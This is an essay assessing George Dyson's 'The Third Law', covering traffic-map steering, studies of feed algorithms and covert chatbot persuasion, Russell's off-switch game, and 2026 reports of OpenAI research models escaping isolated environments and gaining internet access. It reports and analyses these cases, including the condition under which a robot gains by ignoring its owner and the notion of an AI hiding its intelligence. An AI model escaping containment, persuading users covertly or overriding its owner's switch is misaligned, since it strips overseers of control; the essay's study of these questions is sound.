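Dyson asks early in the essay who rules over the machines, and he gives three answers. One is that companies do. He writes that "the new gatekeepers" rule a growing sector of the world by controlling the flow of information. Another is that nobody does: "No one is at the controls." The third is that the systems themselves have taken over. He writes that the search engine "has begun to control, rather than simply catalog or index, human thought".

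Dyson gives the first two answers in consecutive sentences. He says readers are fooling themselves if they imagine individuals still in control behind the curtain, and then says that the gatekeepers rule. Both can be true if the companies rule people without controlling the machines. A company can decide who gets to use a search engine, and take the profits, without controlling how the search engine changes what people think. This reading makes the best sense of the essay, though Dyson never states it.

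Edge's editors preferred the first answer. They introduced the essay by announcing the rise of "a state perhaps best described as Oligarchia". Dyson does not use that word in the essay, and writes only that governments "are being left behind".

The journalist Nick Bilton took up the essay in Vanity Fair two days after it appeared. The excerpt on Edge, *No One Is at the Controls* (Bilton, 2019), names Mark Zuckerberg, Jeff Bezos, Sergey Brin and Larry Page as the people who had grown rich, whereas Dyson named nobody. In the longer text, which Low (2019) reposted as *What If Tech Leaders Have Already Lost Control Of The Technology They Created?*, Bilton argues that the companies rule the world but have lost control of algorithms written by huge numbers of engineers, "none of whom control a single input or output". But the lack of control by any single engineer doesn't show that the companies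 have lost control. An airline can change its timetable even though no single employee controls it. A better test of control is whether somebody who wanted a different result could get it.

### When a model changes what it models

Dyson bases the other two answers on his claim that search engines, traffic maps and social networks have become the things they modelled. A traffic map helps produce the traffic it reports, whereas a weather forecast does not change the weather. Search engines rank pages partly by the links to them, and people tend to link to pages they found through a search engine.

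The claim is most accurate for social networks, where a connection is only an entry in the network's records. It goes too far for the other two. In 2020 the artist Simon Weckert pulled a handcart holding 99 phones through Berlin, and Google Maps showed a traffic jam on a nearly empty street. That error was possible only because the map was still a model of the street.

In *The Third Law*, Dyson calls the traffic map "a fully decentralized control system". A small example shows what he means. Suppose that 1,100 cars must choose between a highway and a side road, and that each road slows down as it fills:

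Highway: 10 + x/50 minutes, with x cars on it

Side road: 20 + y/100 minutes, with y cars on it

If 800 cars take the highway and 300 take the side road, the highway takes 26 minutes and the side road takes 23. Drivers who see this on a live map start switching to the side road. They stop when 700 cars are on the highway and 400 are on the side road, because both routes then take 24 minutes. The drivers reach this split without anyone choosing it or a computer having to calculate it.

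Now suppose the map's operator secretly adds three minutes to the time displayed for the highway. Drivers switch until the two displayed times are equal, which happens at 600 and 500 cars.

| | Cars on highway | True highway time | Cars on side road | True side road time | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest map | 700 | 24 min | 400 | 24 min | 24.0 min |
| Three false minutes | 600 | 22 min (25 displayed) | 500 | 25 min | 23.4 min |

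The operator has moved 100 cars without giving anyone an order, so an operator can still steer a system in which control is decentralised. The average trip gets shorter, so an operator might do this with good intentions, although 500 drivers each lose a minute. The same method would work just as well for sending cars past a shop that had paid for the traffic.

Dyson writes that the system contains no controlling model "except the system itself". Google Maps, the best-known service of this kind, does not fit that description. It combines live reports with records of past traffic to predict traffic on each road later in the journey, and in 2020 Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind described the neural network they had trained to improve those predictions. Google also decides what counts as a good route. In 2021 it began directing American drivers by default to the route that burns less fuel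 when the arrival times are about the same. Google cannot dictate how many cars end up on each road, but it can influence the number much as the three false minutes would, and in this case it did so openly.

Dyson's historical precedent has the same weakness. He traces the traffic map back to SAGE, a computer network the United States built in the 1950s to detect hostile aircraft, and to Sabre, the airline reservation system that grew out of it. Sabre and its successors, he writes, came to control "with decentralized intelligence, where airliners would fly, and when". But a company controlled Sabre, and a government was able to restrain that company. American Airlines owned the system and gave its own flights better places on travel agents' screens until US regulators banned the practice in 1984.

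### How much feeds and chatbots change people's minds

The claim that these systems control human thought is harder to assess in theory, but researchers have tested parts of it on real users. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) report an experiment with 4,965 American users of the social network X in the summer of 2023. They randomly assigned each person to either the feed that X's algorithm ranks or a feed with the newest posts first, and paid them to use it for about seven weeks.

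Among people who had been using the plain feed, those who switched to the ranked one became somewhat more conservative on current issues. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues Republicans consider important, and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. On an index of all the questions about policy and current events, they moved by 0.12 standard deviations, a small effect. If the group's answers formed a bell curve, that would take a person from the middle to about the 55th percentile. The ranked feed had no detectable effect on which party people supported or how they felt about the other party.

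Switching the algorithm off did not reverse the change. Gauthier and colleagues think this is because the ranked feed leads people to follow conservative activists, and they keep following them afterwards. This supports Dyson to some degree, since a ranking program shifted opinions and the shift remained after the program was switched off. It is less clear whether anyone intended the shift. Elon Musk had owned the company for more than six months by then, but an earlier study that Gauthier and colleagues cite found that the algorithm already favoured right-wing posts in 2016, under different owners. The lean could have begun as a side effect, but X can change the ranking at any time.

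Outsiders can do it too. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a browser extension to reorder volunteers' X feeds without the company's help. A language model picked out posts that expressed hostility to the other party or to democratic norms. After a week with most of those posts pushed down the feed, people felt about 2 degrees warmer towards the other party, on a scale from 0 to 100. A separate group, who saw more of the posts, felt about 2.5 degrees colder. The researchers could therefore shift people's feelings slightly in either direction, and roughly three quarters of the participants noticed no effect on their experience of X.

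Chatbots can argue with each person individually, but that doesn't necessarily make them a more powerful instrument. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. One group had a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second had an ordinary chatbot, and the third had an ordinary chatbot and then a single conversation in which it openly tried to persuade them. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the one open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, those effects equal 1 and 21 percentage points.

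The covert chatbot had to wait for people to raise the subject, and most people probably do not often discuss economic policy with a chatbot. A company willing to raise the subject itself might do better. Open persuasion wears off. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, contacted people again some time after conversations with an AI persuader and found that its effect had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9. The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero.

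None of these effects comes close to controlling human thought. But each experiment compares people who use one version of a system with people who use another, and both groups live in a society where the system exists. If search engines have changed what counts as knowledge for everyone, as Dyson believes, experiments of this kind would not detect it.

### The three laws

Search engines and feeds can influence people without being intelligent, and Dyson thinks control deserves more attention than intelligence. But in *The Third Law* he also bases a claim about intelligent machines on three laws.

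He names the first after the British cybernetician W. Ross Ashby. In Dyson's wording, an effective control system must be as complex as the system it controls. Ashby's own law is narrower and concerns how many different responses a controller has, compared with how many different disturbances it faces. In the simplest case, a controller with 3 responses that faces 12 disturbances cannot reduce the number of different outcomes below 12/3 = 4. A thermostat that can only turn the heating on and off is far simpler than the house it heats, yet it works well in winter. It fails in a heatwave because it has no way to cool the house.

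People might well need something as complicated as an intelligent machine to determine everything it does, but just to be able to stop it, they need one response that always works.

The second law, which Dyson attributes to John von Neumann, is that the simplest complete model of an organism is the organism itself. But control doesn't always require a complete model. Doctors can lower a patient's blood pressure with nothing like a complete model of the human body.

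The third law, Dyson's own, is that no system can be both simple enough to understand and complicated enough to behave intelligently. Dyson points out that people can build things they do not understand, so intelligent machines could arrive before anybody understands intelligence, even though some people might find the law comforting. He was right. Developers have since produced very capable language models by training weights that nobody wrote and nobody can fully explain.

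Dyson offers no proof of the third law and doesn't define understanding, so it is hard to say what would refute the law. Researchers have made some progress in explaining particular behaviours. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic traced how a Claude model completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found a pattern of activity inside the model that stood for Texas, an intermediate step between "Dallas" and the answer, "Austin". When they replaced it with the pattern for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This understanding is useful because it let them change the answer by changing its cause. But they reported that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so the third law so far looks right about whole models, though it looks wrong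 about single steps of reasoning.

### Proof and faith

Dyson concludes from the loophole that "provably 'good' AI is a myth" and that people's relationship with true AI will always be a matter of faith.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who contributed to the same collection as Dyson, has argued for years that provably beneficial AI is possible. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, he proposes machines whose only goal is to satisfy human preferences. These machines would start out uncertain what those preferences are and learn about them from what people do. Russell thinks such a machine would have a reason to let people switch it off.

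Russell and three colleagues worked this out mathematically in a 2017 paper, *The Off-Switch Game*. Suppose a robot thinks an action has a 60 percent chance of being worth 10 points to its owner and a 40 percent chance of being worth −10. If it acts without asking, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it switches itself off, the value is 0. If it lets the owner decide, and the owner knows which case is true, the owner will prevent the bad action, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot therefore does best by letting the owner control the switch.

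The result depends on its assumptions. If the owner makes the wrong choice a fraction e of the time, waiting is worth 6(1 − e) − 4e, or 6 − 10e. If the owner is wrong more than 40 percent of the time, this value falls below 2 and the robot does better by ignoring the owner. A robot that is certain it knows what the owner wants also gains nothing by waiting.

So Dyson is mistaken if he means that nobody can prove anything reassuring about an intelligent machine. Russell's argument depends only on what the robot is trying to achieve and how uncertain it is, not on how it thinks. But developers don't know how to give today's language models exactly that goal, or how to check that a trained model has it. They can only infer a model's goals from its behaviour, so a proof about an ideal robot doesn't apply to it, and Dyson's scepticism about existing systems is still justified.

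Dyson's use of the word "faith" has caused some confusion. At the meeting that Edge published in August 2019, he said that the real test of an intelligent machine is whether it is clever enough not to reveal its intelligence, and that he believed in such AI without needing proof. The art historian Caroline Jones asked whether he was recommending faith in the goodness of AI. He said no, and that he was "more suspicious than Norbert Wiener", the founder of cybernetics, who had warned against handing such machines to corporations. Dyson meant faith that AI exists. That belief can't be disproved, because a machine with no intelligence would pass his test as easily as one hiding its intelligence.

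### Can developers stop their own models?

In 2026, AI developers had to answer a practical version of Dyson's question about who is in control. In August, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training after an unreleased model got out of its isolated environment, as Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. From 20 September to 1 October, it again stopped training and testing its most capable models because a research model had gained limited internet access.

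OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without a live internet connection, according to its November statement, *Managing frontier AI risk*. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway, the job stops automatically, and staff can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order, according to the Japanese news outlet Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026).

These measures count against the claim that no one is in control. OpenAI's managers were able to stop the training when they wanted to. They did not have to understand the models first, because a halt was all they asked for. But both pauses followed a failure of containment, and an order to halt helps only if a person or a monitoring program notices the trouble in time.

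Many of the people closest to the work are still worried. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen sources, who said that the gap between the power of AI and human control over it was growing dangerously fast. She reports in Axios that Anthropic and OpenAI both have unreleased models that were hard to contain or control in internal tests, and that many employees no longer believe the strongest models can be released safely. Some of her sources think the problem is fixable, and others want training to stop. These anonymous employees may be unrepresentative, but companies aren't neutral about their own safeguards either.

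OpenAI itself doesn't claim it can prove its models safe. In September it proposed that developers should have to write structured safety documents before continuing a certain kind of advanced training. Ideally these would be "safety cases", the evidence-based arguments that other dangerous industries use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls them "an aspirational north star" and says it will be difficult to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. Safety cases fall well short of proof, but they are much better than faith because outsiders can check and reject them.

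A model in a company's data centre is also the easiest case for human control. Dyson was more concerned with powers that "escape into the wild", and in practice nobody can halt a service that millions of people have built their work around, even if its owner could technically turn it off.

### A quieter worry

Dyson later described a danger that could arise even if developers kept control of AI. The photographer Christopher Michel wrote about visiting him in *George Dyson: The Canoe and the Code*. Michel gives no year, but he mentions a book reprinted in 2020, so the profile is later than the essay. He reports that Dyson worries less about the usual apocalyptic scenarios than about "Good AI" that works too well. People might gradually hand over their judgment, critical thinking and even curiosity to it, until it displaced their capacity to reason.

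In 2019 Dyson put "good" in quotation marks because nobody could prove that an AI was good. He later worried about AI that is good, as far as its users can tell. In Clarke's novel, people living under the helpful Overlords similarly almost give up original science. The persuasion experiments cannot settle whether Dyson is right, because they measure how much a machine changes people's opinions, and he worries that people will stop forming their own. To test that, researchers would have to follow people for years and see how well they reason without the machine.
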